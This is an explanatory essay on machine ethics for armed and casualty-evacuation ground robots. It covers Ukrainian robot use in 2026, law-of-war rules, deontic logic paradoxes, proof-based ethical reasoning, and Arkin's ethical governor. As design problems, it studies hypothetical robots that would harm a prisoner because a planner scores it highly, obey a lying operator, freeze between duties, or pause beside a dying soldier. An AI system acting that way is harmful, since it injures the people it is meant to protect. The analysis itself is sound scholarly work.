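# Machine Ethics for Autonomous Ground Robots That Fight Alongside Soldiers

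## Combat robots on the ground and what machine ethics asks

An unmanned ground vehicle, or ground robot, is a land vehicle with no one aboard. An operator drives it remotely, its own software drives it, or they share the driving. Armed versions go back at least to the First World War. *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine's front line* (Noone, 2026) mentions one from that war, the remote-controlled Schneider Crocodile, which the French army deployed. Both armies in the Russia-Ukraine war now use ground robots routinely, mostly to carry things and sometimes to shoot, and engineers are handing more of the driving and observation to software. Machine ethics is the study of how to make a machine's own choices conform to ethical rules or reasons. It becomes a practical matter when the software of an armed ground robot begins to make choices.

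### Ground robots in Ukraine in late 2026

Ukrainian ground robots completed 31,769 supply and evacuation missions in November 2026, more than a thousand a day, up from 7,511 in January, according to Defence Ministry figures in UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Robotic Army Is Growing Fast*. Ukraine relies on robots for this work mainly because Russian first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers through an on-board camera, have made the strip near the front too deadly for ordinary vehicles to bring up supplies or fetch the wounded. Farrell (2026), in *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month*, reported robot companies or battalions in almost every Ukrainian brigade.

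Units have a motive to overstate the count, because each successful mission earns them points that they can exchange for equipment, although specialists from Brave1, a Ukrainian defence-innovation cluster, check the entries. The count also leaves out failures, which may be common. The Lowy Institute cites a Ukrainian officer who said that, under some conditions, four trips in five fail because of Russian drones and rough ground.

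Combat is a small part of the robots' work. Bidochko (2026), in *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival*, reported that in the 3rd Assault Brigade, one of the heaviest users, about 95 per cent of robot tasks are supply or evacuation and 2 per cent are combat. If other brigades resembled it, robots would still carry out several hundred combat missions a month. The size of Russia's fleet is harder to estimate. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*, compared that claim of over 4,000 with the Ukrainian General Staff's own tally of 3,213 for the whole period since 2022, and the two figures cannot both be full counts of the same thing.

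The best-known armed mission took place in the summer of 2025. A single Droid TW 12.7, a tracked vehicle with a heavy machine gun, covered a contested crossroads for 45 days in place of an infantry team. Its operator sat about 10 kilometres away (Washington Technology, *A Ukrainian ground robot defended a position from Russian assault*, 2026). Drones overhead spotted movement and sent the operator targeting data (Small Wars Journal, *The Little (Ukrainian) Robot that Could*, 2026). According to the commander, the robot drove out each day and withdrew to cover each evening (Defence Leaders, *Ukrainian Combat Robot Holds Frontline Position for Six Weeks*). It "held" the crossroads in the sense that Russian troops did not get through, and even the evidence for that comes from the unit and its parent corps.

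The same commander, who goes by "Makar", leads NC13, a unit whose only job is to attack and defend with robots, and which advertises 6,000 lives saved. According to Tucha (2026), in *How "Makar" is building the NC13 ground strike drone unit*, that number counts the people whom robots replaced. For example, destroying a dugout might take up to eight soldiers, and the unit sent two explosive robots instead. Many of those soldiers would have come back alive, so the figure measures danger avoided and overstates deaths prevented.

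A more ambitious attack went badly in early November 2026, when 28 armed robots advanced without infantry on Russian positions near Lyman, in Donetsk region. Defense Express' *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman* reports that 18 carried two anti-tank launchers each, two carried automatic grenade launchers, and eight carried explosives to detonate at the enemy's positions. All these numbers come from Russian Telegram channels, and so does the explanation of the failure. The Russian account, which appears in 24 Канал's *Первый в истории штурм с использованием исключительно роботов*, is that massed first-person-view drones and munitions dropped from the air stopped the robots. Axe (2026), in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, also judged that the Russian drones had won. If so, the attack failed because of the same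 threat that had driven ordinary vehicles off the roads, not because of bad software or a misjudged target.

"Without soldiers" means without soldiers at the point of attack. After another robots-only assault, near Kupiansk, the Khartiia corps of Ukraine's National Guard reminded people watching its video that dozens of planners, operators, engineers and mechanics had worked on the operation, in a statement carried by UNITED24 Media.

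Software has come furthest in driving. In October 2026 Khartiia's Lava regiment sent a supply robot along a 20-kilometre route in the Kharkiv sector, and software drove 93 per cent of the way, according to Militarnyi's *Ukrainian AI-Powered UGV Autonomously Travels 19 km During Logistics Mission* (2026). A separate system had first travelled the route with lidar, which measures distance by laser, to build a three-dimensional model of the terrain. During the run, the robot's cameras detected the road, its edges and obstacles, and the software chose the manoeuvres. An operator could change the route and set speeds, and took the controls for 1.4 kilometres. Mukhina (2026), in *Ukrainian troops scan the route with a laser, build a 3D map*, describes what seems to be the same run as one with "no one steering", which is accurate except for the 1.4 kilometres the operator drove.

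There may already be a longer operation. Katola (2026), in *AI drives Ukrainian ground robots on 17-hour front-line route*, reports that the maker, Tencore, claims it was the first of its kind in the world. In an interview a few weeks earlier, Tencore had said its first combat mission was "maybe" the world's first.

### Driving, aiming and choosing a target

The word "autonomous" is too broad for these cases, which differ in what the software did. Under remote control, an operator steers, aims and fires over a link. The machine gun at the crossroads worked this way, and so, by all accounts, did the launchers near Lyman. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) describes most ground robots as still remotely operated.

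In autonomous driving, a person sets the destination and the software finds the route. The Lava run is a clear example, but it has no bearing on weapons because the vehicle was carrying supplies.

In assisted aiming, software finds and marks people or vehicles in the camera image and may help aim the gun, but a person decides whether to fire. The Lowy Institute reports that DevDroid, the maker of the crossroads robot, has added such detection software to its vehicles, using several cameras and thermal imaging to help operators see people farther away. A robot that a Ukrainian uncrewed boat landed on the Russian-held Kinburn Spit in July 2026 had an "AI-assisted targeting system". That phrase does not specify which tasks the software handled, but Bidochko calls the gun module remotely operated, which suggests that a person fired it.

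An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. None of the reported Ukrainian ground cases shows a robot doing this. Armies have reasons to keep such use quiet, so the lack of a report is only weak evidence that no one has tried it.

One tactic is hard to classify. The Third Army Corps, to which NC13 belongs, uses heavy flying drones to drop ground robots more than 10 kilometres behind Russian lines. According to 24 Канал, the robots then move autonomously towards assigned targets. Because a person has chosen the target, the definition above counts this as autonomous driving with a weapon on board. But a person who assigns a dugout as the target has chosen only a place. If the soldiers have left and a family has moved in by the time the robot arrives, and no one is watching its cameras, the robot will attack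 the family without anyone having decided to do so.

*Autonomous Military Robotics* (Lin, Bekey and Abney, 2008), a study for the US Navy, defines autonomy as a machine's capacity, once activated, to operate without external control "at least in some areas of operation". By this definition, a vehicle can drive autonomously but depend wholly on an operator to fire its weapons. The study does not count a machine that depends entirely on its operator as a robot, so the crossroads vehicle might well not qualify. Common usage does count remote-controlled vehicles as robots, and "ground robot" here includes them.

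### What changes when the robot fights beside soldiers

Before an air strike, planners have usually had time to study the target from above, and their own troops are at a known distance. Aircraft do sometimes attack close to friendly infantry, but this is among the riskier things they do. A robot on a village street has cameras close to the ground, so a wall, a hedge or a parked car hides whatever is behind it. Soldiers from its own side and local residents move within metres of its gun and cross its line of fire without warning.

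Much of what it can see is also ambiguous. DW accompanied Ukrainian soldiers near the front who were puzzling over marks that looked like animal tracks but might have been left by someone fetching water. They had also just received a report of a civilian vehicle that stopped for a few minutes beside a clump of trees. Either could mean nothing or be a sign of an enemy hideout.

Jamming, weather and terrain can all interrupt the radio link between a robot and its operator. A fibre-optic cable is immune to jamming, but RAND points out that it limits the robot's range and that a blast can cut it. Starlink, the satellite internet service, has given Ukrainian operators steadier connections, though a researcher whom Noone interviewed called it "not impervious". Near Pokrovsk in March 2026, a drone hit a robot on a 12-hour trip to retrieve a wounded soldier, and the robot briefly lost communications;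 the soldier survived. A supply robot that loses its link can stop, but if an armed robot stops while covering a soldier in the open, that soldier may be killed. Much of the pressure for autonomy comes from lost links, because the obvious remedy is to move functions from the operator to software on board the robot.

Unlike a missile, a ground robot can also do something other than attack the people it encounters. Three Russian soldiers surrendered to a Ukrainian ground robot near Lyman in January 2026, and an evacuation robot can carry a wounded person away.

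The Ukrainian combat cases mostly lack the hardest of these features. Commanders sent the robots so that no soldier had to be there, and few people pass through a crossroads under constant attack. Success there is poor evidence of how the robots would perform on a crowded street. Yet armed robots would next have to work in mixed teams with soldiers if they are to help with work that still needs infantry, such as clearing trenches and buildings.

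The examples from here on come from an invented patrol. Eight soldiers, including the sergeant in command, are searching a village that enemy fighters held until yesterday and where some families still live. Two robots go with them. One has a machine gun, cameras and a thermal imager, and a soldier in the patrol operates it. Its software can drive the robot and mark people in its images. It can also choose targets and fire without the operator if the sergeant switches that function on, which the Ukrainian machines described above have not been reported to do. The other robot is unarmed and carries casualties. The radio link to both robots keeps dropping out among the houses.

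### The rules that bind the patrol

The law of war binds the sergeant whether or not a robot is present. Distinction is the duty to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, such as a gun position or an ammunition store. Civilians are protected except while they take a direct part in the fighting. If in doubt, the attacker must treat a person as a civilian, so a man who runs out of a house carrying a long, unidentified object is not yet a lawful target.

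Proportionality applies when the target is lawful. It forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. The attack is judged by what the commander could reasonably foresee at the time, regardless of the outcome, and the law gives no formula for weighing lives against military advantage. A sniper in an upstairs room is a lawful target, but destroying the house to kill him may be unlawful if a family is on the ground floor.

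Precautions in attack are the steps an attacker must take before and during the use of force. The attacker must do everything feasible to check what the target is, choose the means and timing that spare civilians most, give a warning where circumstances permit, and call off the attack if the target turns out to be the wrong one or the harm excessive. The duty to call off an attack is hardest to meet with a machine that might keep going after its communications link has failed.

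A person becomes hors de combat ("out of the fight") when they are captured, clearly show that they intend to surrender, or cannot defend themselves because of wounds or sickness. This can happen in the second between aiming and firing a weapon. From then on, no one may attack them as long as they commit no hostile act and do not try to escape.

Rules of engagement are orders that set out when, where and how troops may or must use force in a given mission. They can be stricter than the law, for example by banning grenades in a village or allowing shots only at people whom a soldier has seen firing, but they cannot permit what the law forbids. Commanders revise them as missions change, so a robot that still follows last week's rules may be violating its current orders.

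### Following constraints and being a moral agent

While an armed robot is under remote control, ethical questions about its fire concern the operator and the sergeant. Machine ethics concerns the decisions the software makes, some of which can already put people at risk. A driving program that steers around a crater may choose a path over a wounded man lying in the grass. A detection program that marks a farmer with a spade as a possible fighter influences the person who decides whether to fire.

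Such software could be designed to make a robot follow ethical constraints or, more ambitiously, to make it a moral agent. To make a robot follow constraints, its designers prevent it from taking certain actions, for example by blocking the gun whenever it points towards the village clinic on the map. The robot does not need to understand why clinics matter. A moral agent, as Lin and colleagues use the term, can make moral judgements and choose its actions accordingly. People commonly think moral agents can be blamed when they choose badly.

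Lin and colleagues argued that engineers could put off the second project because a battlefield robot need only comply with the laws of war and the rules of engagement, or act ethically in the particular situations an army deploys it for. They adopted the roboticist Ronald Arkin's benchmark that the machine should do better than human soldiers, above all by committing fewer war crimes. They thought this a low standard, given how often soldiers break the rules, and expected a machine without fear, anger or a wish for revenge to have an advantage. They conceded that compliance might be less straightforward than it first appears.

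Remote control has since weakened the part of the argument that rests on emotion. An operator 10 kilometres from the gun can still be tired or vengeful, but does not need to shoot first to stay alive. Remote control therefore provides part of the gain that Lin and colleagues expected from autonomy, while a human still makes every decision to fire. A fair assessment compares autonomous software with that operator as well as with a frightened rifleman.

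The larger difficulty is that some of the law may not have the form of a constraint. The rule about the clinic does, but the rule of proportionality depends on the word "excessive", which does not seem to. Either people must define "excessive" beforehand in terms that a program can check on the spot, or the program must itself weigh the family on the ground floor against the sniper upstairs. That weighing would be very close to the moral judgement that the modest project was supposed to do without.

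## Obligation, permission and prohibition in logic

A program that cannot yet judge whether harm is "excessive" might still follow simpler rules, such as "stay with a wounded soldier" or "do not fire towards the clinic". Deontic logic, the logic of what is obligatory, permitted and forbidden, can express such rules precisely enough for a machine to calculate with them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) dates it as a full branch of logic from 1951, when Georg Henrik von Wright modelled it on the logic of necessity and possibility. Engineers adopted it because it lets them prove what a set of rules requires in a given case. However, the standard version fails on some small sets of sensible orders.

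### Operators and axioms

Let p stand for any sentence, say "the robot waits at the well". O(p) means that p is obligatory. The other two notions need only O and the sign ¬, which means "not":

- P(p), "p is permitted", means ¬O(¬p): there is no duty to avoid p.
- F(p), "p is forbidden", means O(¬p): there is a duty to avoid p.

Every act falls into exactly one of three classes: obligatory, forbidden or optional. An act is optional if neither doing it nor omitting it is obligatory. This division holds only if obligations never conflict.

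Standard deontic logic takes over ordinary propositional logic and adds two axioms and a rule. The arrow means "if ... then".

- Axiom K: O(p → q) → (O(p) → O(q)). If it ought to be that p brings q with it, and p ought to be, then q ought to be.
- Axiom D: O(p) → ¬O(¬p). If p is obligatory, its opposite is not.
- Necessitation: if p is a theorem, meaning that logic alone proves it, then O(p) is a theorem too.

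Necessitation applies only to theorems, so the fact that the robot is at the well does not make it obligatory for the robot to be there. O(p) also does not imply p, since people and machines break rules. In the usual interpretation, a possible course of events is "acceptable" if no one breaks a duty in it. O(p) is true if p holds in every acceptable course of events, and P(p) is true if p holds in at least one.

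Deontic logic can produce odd consequences even when no rules conflict. If the robot ought to bring the medical kit, it follows that it ought to bring the kit or burn it, because bringing the kit logically implies bringing it or burning it. A planner that handled derived duties one at a time could then fulfill this one by burning the kit. This is Ross's paradox, which was originally about posting a letter. *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (Engesser and Ciabattoni, 2026) avoids it by applying the obligation operator O only to simple sentences, never to sentences joined by "or".

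### Duties that follow a breach

Suppose the sergeant gives the casualty robot three rules. It ought to stay with a wounded soldier. If it stays, it ought to keep radio silence, because a signal could reveal the soldier's position to the enemy. If it leaves, it ought to call for help, because the soldier is now alone. Then the robot leaves, perhaps backing away because its software misclassifies drifting smoke as an obstacle.

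The rule about calling for help is a contrary-to-duty obligation, a duty that applies only after a breach of another duty. Armies rely on such rules because so much of their planning concerns what to do when something has gone wrong. Roderick Chisholm showed in 1963 that standard deontic logic handles them badly. Write s for "the robot stays" and h for "the robot calls for help by radio", so that radio silence is ¬h. The natural translation is:

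1. O(s). The robot ought to stay.
2. O(s → ¬h). It ought to be that if the robot stays, it keeps silent.
3. ¬s → O(h). If the robot leaves, it ought to call for help.
4. ¬s. The robot leaves.

Four more steps lead to a contradiction:

5. O(s) → O(¬h), from line 2 by axiom K.
6. O(¬h), from lines 1 and 5.
7. O(h), from lines 3 and 4.
8. ¬O(¬h), from line 7 by axiom D.

Lines 6 and 8 contradict each other, even though the sergeant's orders were consistent. In classical logic any statement follows from a contradiction, so a theorem prover working from these lines could prove that the robot may drive over the casualty.

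Rewording either line avoids the contradiction but makes the line redundant. If line 2 becomes s → O(¬h), it follows from the fact that the robot has left, since an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true in this logic. If line 3 becomes O(¬s → h), it follows from line 1, but so does a supposed duty to play music after leaving. In *Automated Reasoning in Deontic Logic*, Furbach, Schon and Stolzenburg (2014) gave their theorem prover a version of the puzzle about theft and punishment. The prover detected the contradiction in the natural translation, and it can also find redundant rules. A check like this would be worth running on a robot's orders before a mission, because a long list of rules can contain a contradiction that no one would notice by reading it.

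Giving up axiom D does not fix the standard system. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* explains that the robot would still have a duty to call and a duty not to call, and that in the usual systems one such pair makes everything both obligatory and forbidden. The robot would also have a duty to stay *and* call for help, although its only reason to call was that it had left.

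A more successful repair replaces O(p) with a two-place, or dyadic, operator. O(q/p) means that q is obligatory given p. Van der Torre, Parent and Sun, in *Handout Lecture 2*, explain it by ranking possible situations from better to worse. O(q/p) is true if q holds in all the best situations among those where p holds. For the casualty robot the ranking could run as follows:

| Rank | What the robot does |
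|---|---|
| Best | Stays and keeps silent |
| Second | Stays and calls |
| Third | Leaves and calls |
| Worst | Leaves and keeps silent |

The sergeant's statements can now all be true together. The robot stays in the best situation overall, so O(s) holds. The best situation in which it stays has no call, so O(¬h/s) holds. The best situation in which it leaves has a call, so O(h/¬s) holds. The robot has left, which is consistent with all three obligations. The derivation stops at line 7, because O(h) no longer follows from O(h/¬s) and ¬s.

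If the logic blocks that step, it cannot conclude that the robot ought to call, even though the robot has left and has a rule for robots that leave. Logicians call the missing inference factual detachment. Van der Torre and colleagues' system allows it when the fact is "settled", meaning that it can no longer be otherwise. This makes some practical sense, since a robot that has rolled ten metres down the lane should go back, while one stuck in a ditch on the far side of the village should call. But the same system counts whatever is settled as obligatory, so once the robot is in the ditch, its absence becomes a "duty" and the logic no longer registers a breach. Designers would have to record the breach somewhere else.

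Researchers are still working on ways to keep both the ranking and the inference. *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics (Extended Version)* (2026) combines a ranking of situations with an explicit list of norms that can have exceptions. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) requires a derived obligation to be consistent with the known facts. Under this requirement, the robot's departure would cancel both the duty to stay and the duty of silence that depends on it, leaving only the duty to call. Engesser and Ciabattoni treat each conditional norm as a separate item that takes effect when its condition is true. They do not use axiom K, so when the robot has left, no duty of silence follows from the duty to stay.

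A robot needs to treat exceptions to a duty differently from breaches of it. If the sergeant orders the robot away to fetch a second casualty, that order overrides the duty to stay, and no one has done wrong. *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics*, a survey by Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi (2020), treats ethical rules in general as defaults that tolerate exceptions. A robot that confused the two might report a violation whenever it obeyed a new order, or treat every lapse as an exception.

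### Two wounded soldiers and one medical kit

The casualty robot now finds two wounded soldiers, a corporal and a private, but has only one medical kit. Let a stand for "the robot treats the corporal" and b for "the robot treats the private". The robot ought to treat each soldier, so O(a) and O(b) both hold, but the shortage means that a → ¬b. If designers add a → ¬b to the program's axioms, necessitation gives O(a → ¬b). Axiom K then lets the program derive O(¬b) from O(a), while axiom D lets it derive ¬O(¬b) from O(b), which is a contradiction.

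Standard deontic logic rules out conflicts between duties, so it has no way to let one duty outweigh another. Most people would say that a duty to take a choking child to hospital outweighs a duty to keep a lunch appointment, but standard logic cannot express even this easy case. An operator for what to do after someone breaks a rule does not help, because no one has broken a rule in this case.

A machine with a crude rule may also do nothing. The Rensselaer AI and Reasoning (RAIR) Lab at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute cites a demonstration by Alan Winfield, Christian Blum and Wenguo Liu in which a robot had a very simple rule about saving humans. When two of the figures standing in for humans were in danger at once, the robot could get stuck between them and save neither.

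RAIR Lab built its own version of the kit problem in PAGI World, a two-dimensional simulated environment, as part of research funded by the US Office of Naval Research. The simulated robot has a duty to give health packs to injured soldiers, but it has only one pack and meets two of them. It reasons over an encoding of its duties and identifies the dilemma. It then searches for a creative solution, such as dividing the pack in half, and adopts one if it satisfies the duties well enough. If it finds none, it forces itself to choose.

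This prevents the paralysis, but it is hard to judge what counts as "well enough". Two half-doses of painkiller may help both soldiers, while half a tourniquet helps neither. A program needs medical knowledge to tell these cases apart, and a simulated pack that divides neatly does not test for that knowledge. The laboratory's account of the example also gives no reason to prefer one soldier when the robot has to choose, so a coin toss would fit the description.

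Engesser and Ciabattoni offer a more explicit method. In their logic, an act can be both obligatory and forbidden without contradiction. Each norm has a weight, and the program picks the decision with the smallest total weight of violations. If each duty to treat a soldier weighs 1, treating either soldier gives a total of 1 and treating neither gives 2, so the program treats one of them. If the duty to treat the corporal weighs 2 because the corporal is bleeding faster, the program picks the corporal. The method also covers the robot that abandoned its post, since leaving and calling breaks one duty while leaving silently breaks two.

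However, people have to choose the weights. If the list includes "do not endanger civilians" and "protect the patrol", they must decide how much danger to civilians is acceptable for a given gain in soldiers' safety. The same trade-off then applies consistently, even in situations nobody had in mind when choosing the weights.

### Acting only on proof

Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006), in *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*, proposed that robots perform only actions "that can be proved ethically permissible in a human-selected deontic logic". They mainly had hospitals in mind but also mentioned the battlefield.

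In this method, people first choose an ethical code in ordinary language. Bringsjord and colleagues were neutral about its content, which could be utilitarian, Kantian or a mixture. Engineers translate the code into formulas and add general truths about time, events and actions, along with facts about the robot's workplace, such as a hospital's floor plan. Before each significant action, the software searches for a proof that the action is at least permissible. Robots must also perform their obligatory actions, subject to ties and conflicts. If the software cannot reach a verdict, the robot pauses and consults human overseers, who can use software to inspect and extend the reasoning.

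The worked example has two robots in an intensive care unit. One could switch off a patient's life support so that five other people can have organs, and the other could withhold an expensive painkiller to save money. Bringsjord and colleagues wrote four candidate codes and checked whether each guaranteed the best outcome, in which both patients receive proper care. Only the code that forbade both harms did. Furbach and colleagues later expressed the example in standard deontic logic and obtained the same answer with their own prover. The result is not surprising, because the proof assumes that the robots meet their obligations, so a code that forbids both harms rules them out. The example shows that the method works on a problem small enough to solve by hand.

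The main argument for the approach is that a proof justifies more trust than testing does. A valid proof covers every case that fits its premises, while a robot that passes a thousand tests can still fail on the next run. A proof can also give an overseer a readable reason for each action. Ronald Arkin's ethical governor, another logic-based design, checks proposed attacks against coded constraints.

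Requiring proof that an action is permitted is stricter than checking that no rule prohibits it. Suppose the rules of engagement do not mention firing through a wall. A robot whose program permits anything it cannot prove forbidden could fire. The 2006 proposal requires the robot to hold fire unless it can derive permission from its rules.

That caution is usually appropriate for a gun. It is less suitable for the casualty robot, because suspending its behaviour beside a bleeding soldier is also a choice, and the soldier may die as a result. Asking a human also requires a working radio link. A workable version would need a fallback for each task, and designers would have to show that each fallback was also permissible.

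Bringsjord and colleagues acknowledged that Chisholm's puzzle remained unsolved. Their two conditions did not cover what a robot should do after someone, most likely a human colleague, had done wrong. They also conceded that more expressive logics are slower, though they expected a robot's whole theory to contain no more than about four million formulas, which provers of the time could handle fast enough. They advised against sending robots into life-or-death situations if experts cannot state the governing principles in clear language. Proportionality is a borderline case because the rule is short and clear except for the word "excessive".

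They also assumed that machines would be unable to work directly from ordinary language for the foreseeable future. Language models can now do so, and could draft the formulas from a sergeant's written orders. The proof would cover only the formulas, so it would not catch an error in the translation. *Deontological Keyword Bias* (2025) argues that, because language models increasingly make normative judgements for software agents, researchers need to examine how the models interpret words of obligation and resolve conflicts between duties.

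### The deontic cognitive event calculus

Many rules of war depend on what someone believes or intends, which the obligation operator O alone cannot express. For example, a soldier who shoots at a farmer while honestly and reasonably believing him to be a fighter has acted differently from one who knows the man is a farmer. The Rensselaer group therefore developed the deontic cognitive event calculus, a formal logic designed to let machines prove what they ought to do. It has operators for knowledge, belief, intention and obligation, and can also represent events, times and statements about "all" or "some" things.

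Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler (2019), in *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics*, set out a small fragment of it with three operators:

- B(a, t, φ): agent a believes at time t that φ.
- O(a, t, φ, ψ): agent a ought at time t to do ψ if φ holds.
- G(a, t, ψ): agent a has ψ as a goal at time t.

Under one rule of inference, an agent that believes it ought to do ψ when φ holds, and believes that φ holds, has ψ as a goal. For the casualty robot, φ is "I have left the soldier" and ψ is "call for help", so the rule produces the goal of calling for help. The rule restores the inference that the dyadic operator blocked, but applies it to the robot's beliefs, so a false belief produces a goal just as a true one does.

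Each belief includes a time because the morality of an act depends on what the agent believed when it acted. Beliefs also persist in this fragment, so the robot can still use a belief from 10:00 as a premise at 10:05. Programmers must therefore write "the house was empty at 10:00" and not "the house is empty", or the robot will keep reasoning from an outdated observation.

Proving things in such a logic is awkward. A shortcut is to treat "believes" as an ordinary relation between things, but this leads to false conclusions. Suppose the robot believes that the man in the doorway is a fighter, and the man is in fact the village baker. Ordinary logic allows substituting one description for the other, so the robot would "believe" that the baker is a fighter, even if it has never connected the two. Govindarajulu and colleagues' prover replaces each belief or obligation with a plain symbol, runs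 a fast conventional prover, applies the special rules for beliefs and duties, and repeats. They left for future work the proof that this method is sound, meaning that it never "proves" something that does not follow. Until someone proves this for the version a robot runs, the robot's certificate that an action is permissible depends partly on trust in the software.

The group has used the calculus to model the doctrine of double effect, which depends on what an agent intends, and akrasia, or weakness of will, which is doing what one judges one ought not to do. *Akratic robots and the computational logic thereof* (Bringsjord, Naveen Sundar and colleagues, 2014) opens with the example of someone who resolves to stay sober and then drinks until they pass out. RAIR Lab's military example is a robot that has taken an enemy soldier prisoner and "wants" to hurt him. To conclude that it must not,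 the robot needs a definition of akrasia that it can apply to itself. It must also reason about an act it has not performed: "if I had hurt this prisoner, I would have been acting akratically". The "if" of propositional logic cannot express this, because it makes every statement with a false condition true. The calculus handles such reasoning separately, and the laboratory demonstrated the result in a video.

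The patrol's armed robot might contain a planner that gives points for finding out quickly where the enemy has gone, and hurting a captive might score highest. The captive is hors de combat and the rules forbid harming him, so that action would conflict with the robot's obligations. Detecting the conflict is useful only if the ethical reasoning can stop the planner. Otherwise the robot could prove that an action is wrong and still carry it out. In a paper that RAIR Lab lists, Bringsjord and Govindarajulu argue that ethical regulation has to be part of a robot's operating system.

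### False inputs and unforeseen consequences

A proof shows that a conclusion follows from its premises, but the premises themselves can be wrong. A bad ethical code can lead to a bad conclusion, as when the harshest of the four hospital codes made switching off the life support obligatory. Even a sound code can lead to a wrongful killing if a factual premise is false. Suppose a robot mistakes a farmer for an enemy fighter. From "the robot may fire at enemy fighters" and "this man is an enemy fighter", it can validly prove that it may fire at him.

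In *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind*, Briggs shows that a robot can violate a prohibition when it cannot infer the effects of its actions. The example uses a deliberately trivial rule so that the ethical reasoning cannot be at fault. A robot stands among towers of soda cans and must not knock down any tower that does not belong to its operator. It refuses an order to knock down the red tower, which belongs to someone else. But when ordered to face that tower and drive straight ahead, it knocks it down, because it lacks the premise that driving forward destroys whatever is in the way.

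That premise is not enough, because another tower may hide the red one or topple onto it. Working out which of an action's many consequences matter, without examining them all, is a version of the frame problem, an old difficulty in artificial intelligence. A robot needs enough premises to detect the harm, but not so many that it is still calculating when it has to act. Briggs gives the military example of a weapon that, while the enemy attacks, is still working through millions of ways its operators might be misusing it. On the patrol, a robot could obey a rule against shooting civilians and still reverse into a wall that falls on them.

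The soda-can robot also needs a theory of mind, an ability to infer what people believe and intend. Briggs imagines an operator who says that the robot's sensor is broken and that the red tower is really green. A robot that believes everything it is told drives into the tower. A better version checks its sensors and rejects this claim, but then accepts the operator's claim that the owner has given the tower away. The next version stops believing any operator who has given one forbidden order. That version resists the trickster but is useless to an honest user who forgot which tower was which.

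Briggs suggests that the robot ask whether the operator knows the rule, realises that the order would break it, and still wants it carried out. A sergeant under fire may have no time to answer, and a dishonest operator can lie.

Using two robots can make matters worse because their reports may conflict. Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola (2021), in *Automated argument adjudication to solve ethical problems in multi-agent environments*, expect that reports from many artificial agents will almost certainly do so. If the armed robot reports a rifle and the casualty robot, from another angle, reports a crutch, the reports have to be weighed before any proof can begin. A prover that accepted both would again have a contradiction, from which it could prove anything.

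### Rules for a robot that is unsure

Engesser and Ciabattoni include uncertainty in the rules. In their example, a self-driving car ought to move right for an ambulance but must not do so if there is a cyclist on that side. The rule could forbid the move if the car believes there is a cyclist, or if it cannot rule one out. A car that has not checked may move right under the first rule but not under the second.

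The law requires that a person be treated as a civilian in case of doubt. A patrol robot's version of this duty might read, "Do not fire if you cannot rule out that the person is a civilian." Taken literally, this rule would mean the robot could almost never fire, since a camera can hardly ever exclude that possibility. Someone must decide how much doubt should prevent firing, and the logic works with whatever threshold they choose.

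Engesser and Ciabattoni also separate the best decision given the agent's beliefs from the best decision given the facts. In the car example, failing to make way has a weight of 1 and moving into a cyclist's path has a weight of 2. The program uses the worst case that the car's beliefs allow, so a car that is unsure whether the lane is clear stays where it is, even if the lane is clear and moving would have been better. Engesser and Ciabattoni prove that the two decisions are the same when every rule refers only to the agent's own beliefs and those beliefs are true. The people who write the rules can meet the first condition, but smoke, walls and deception can give a robot in a village false beliefs.

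Under the same conditions, a program can quickly convert the problem into a standard form, weighted partial MaxSAT, for which good solvers exist. This is an advantage over richer logics such as the Rensselaer calculus. Solving the converted problem can still take very long in the worst case, so a robot would need a time limit and a rule for what to do when it expires.

*Mechanical Conscience* (2026) proposes giving each norm a numerical degree of compliance, because deontic logics sort actions into permitted, forbidden and obligatory, while a robot's motors need continuous guidance. This works well for a rule such as "keep well away from the clinic", where 60 metres is better than 50, but much less well for the ban on shooting a prisoner, because a high average score could conceal a single killing.

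In *From Actions to Obligations*, Cignarale (2026) derives obligations from likelihood as well as value, so an agent ought to choose the option with the highest expected value. One of the test cases is the Miners' Puzzle. Ten miners are trapped together in one of two shafts, each equally likely, and water is rising. Rescuers can block one shaft. If they block the right one, all ten miners live, and if they block the wrong one, all ten drown. If they block neither, one miner drowns. Blocking a shaft saves five miners on average and blocking neither saves nine, so the rescuers ought to block neither, even though they know that blocking the right shaft would save all ten.

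Worst-case reasoning and minimising expected harm give the same answer for the miners, but they can give different answers about whether to shoot. Suppose a gunman is aiming at one of the patrol, and the armed robot estimates a 1 in 200 chance that a child is behind him in the line of fire. Let failing to protect the soldier count as a harm of 1 and killing a child as a harm of 100. The expected harm of firing is 0.5, which is less than the harm of 1 from holding fire, so a robot that minimises expected harm fires. A robot that assumes the worst compares 100 with 1 and holds its fire. The law contains something of both methods, since proportionality concerns *expected* civilian harm, while the rule on doubtful targets requires caution about who the target is. Whoever writes the robot's logic has to decide in advance which method governs which rule.

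## The ethical governor, a check between decision and weapon

Ronald Arkin's ethical governor combines absolute rules with rules that depend on an estimate of harm, and applies them when a robot is about to fire. Arkin's laboratory at the Georgia Institute of Technology had a prototype running in simulation by 2009, with funding from the US Army Research Office. The project page, Mobile Robot Lab's *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment (ARO)*, describes the aim as "an artificial conscience", which overstates what the design contains.

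### From the sensors to the trigger

The ethical governor sits between the robot's ordinary control software and its weapon, and checks every lethal action the software proposes, such as firing at a man in a doorway. If a proposal fails, the governor replaces it with an acceptable alternative or with no action, and reports the relevant rule to the robot's planner and its operator. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2016), in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, trace the name to the governor on James Watt's steam engine, which kept the engine within set limits.

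An evidence generator turns data from the sensors, the weapons and the mission plan into simple statements, such as "the target is inside the kill zone" (the area where the mission allows attacks) or "the target is near a medical facility". Another statement is that the robot has identified the target. For this, the perception software gives each possible target a class, such as "combatant", and a degree of certainty, which must pass a threshold that people set before the mission. The generator recomputes all the statements each time a new proposal arrives.

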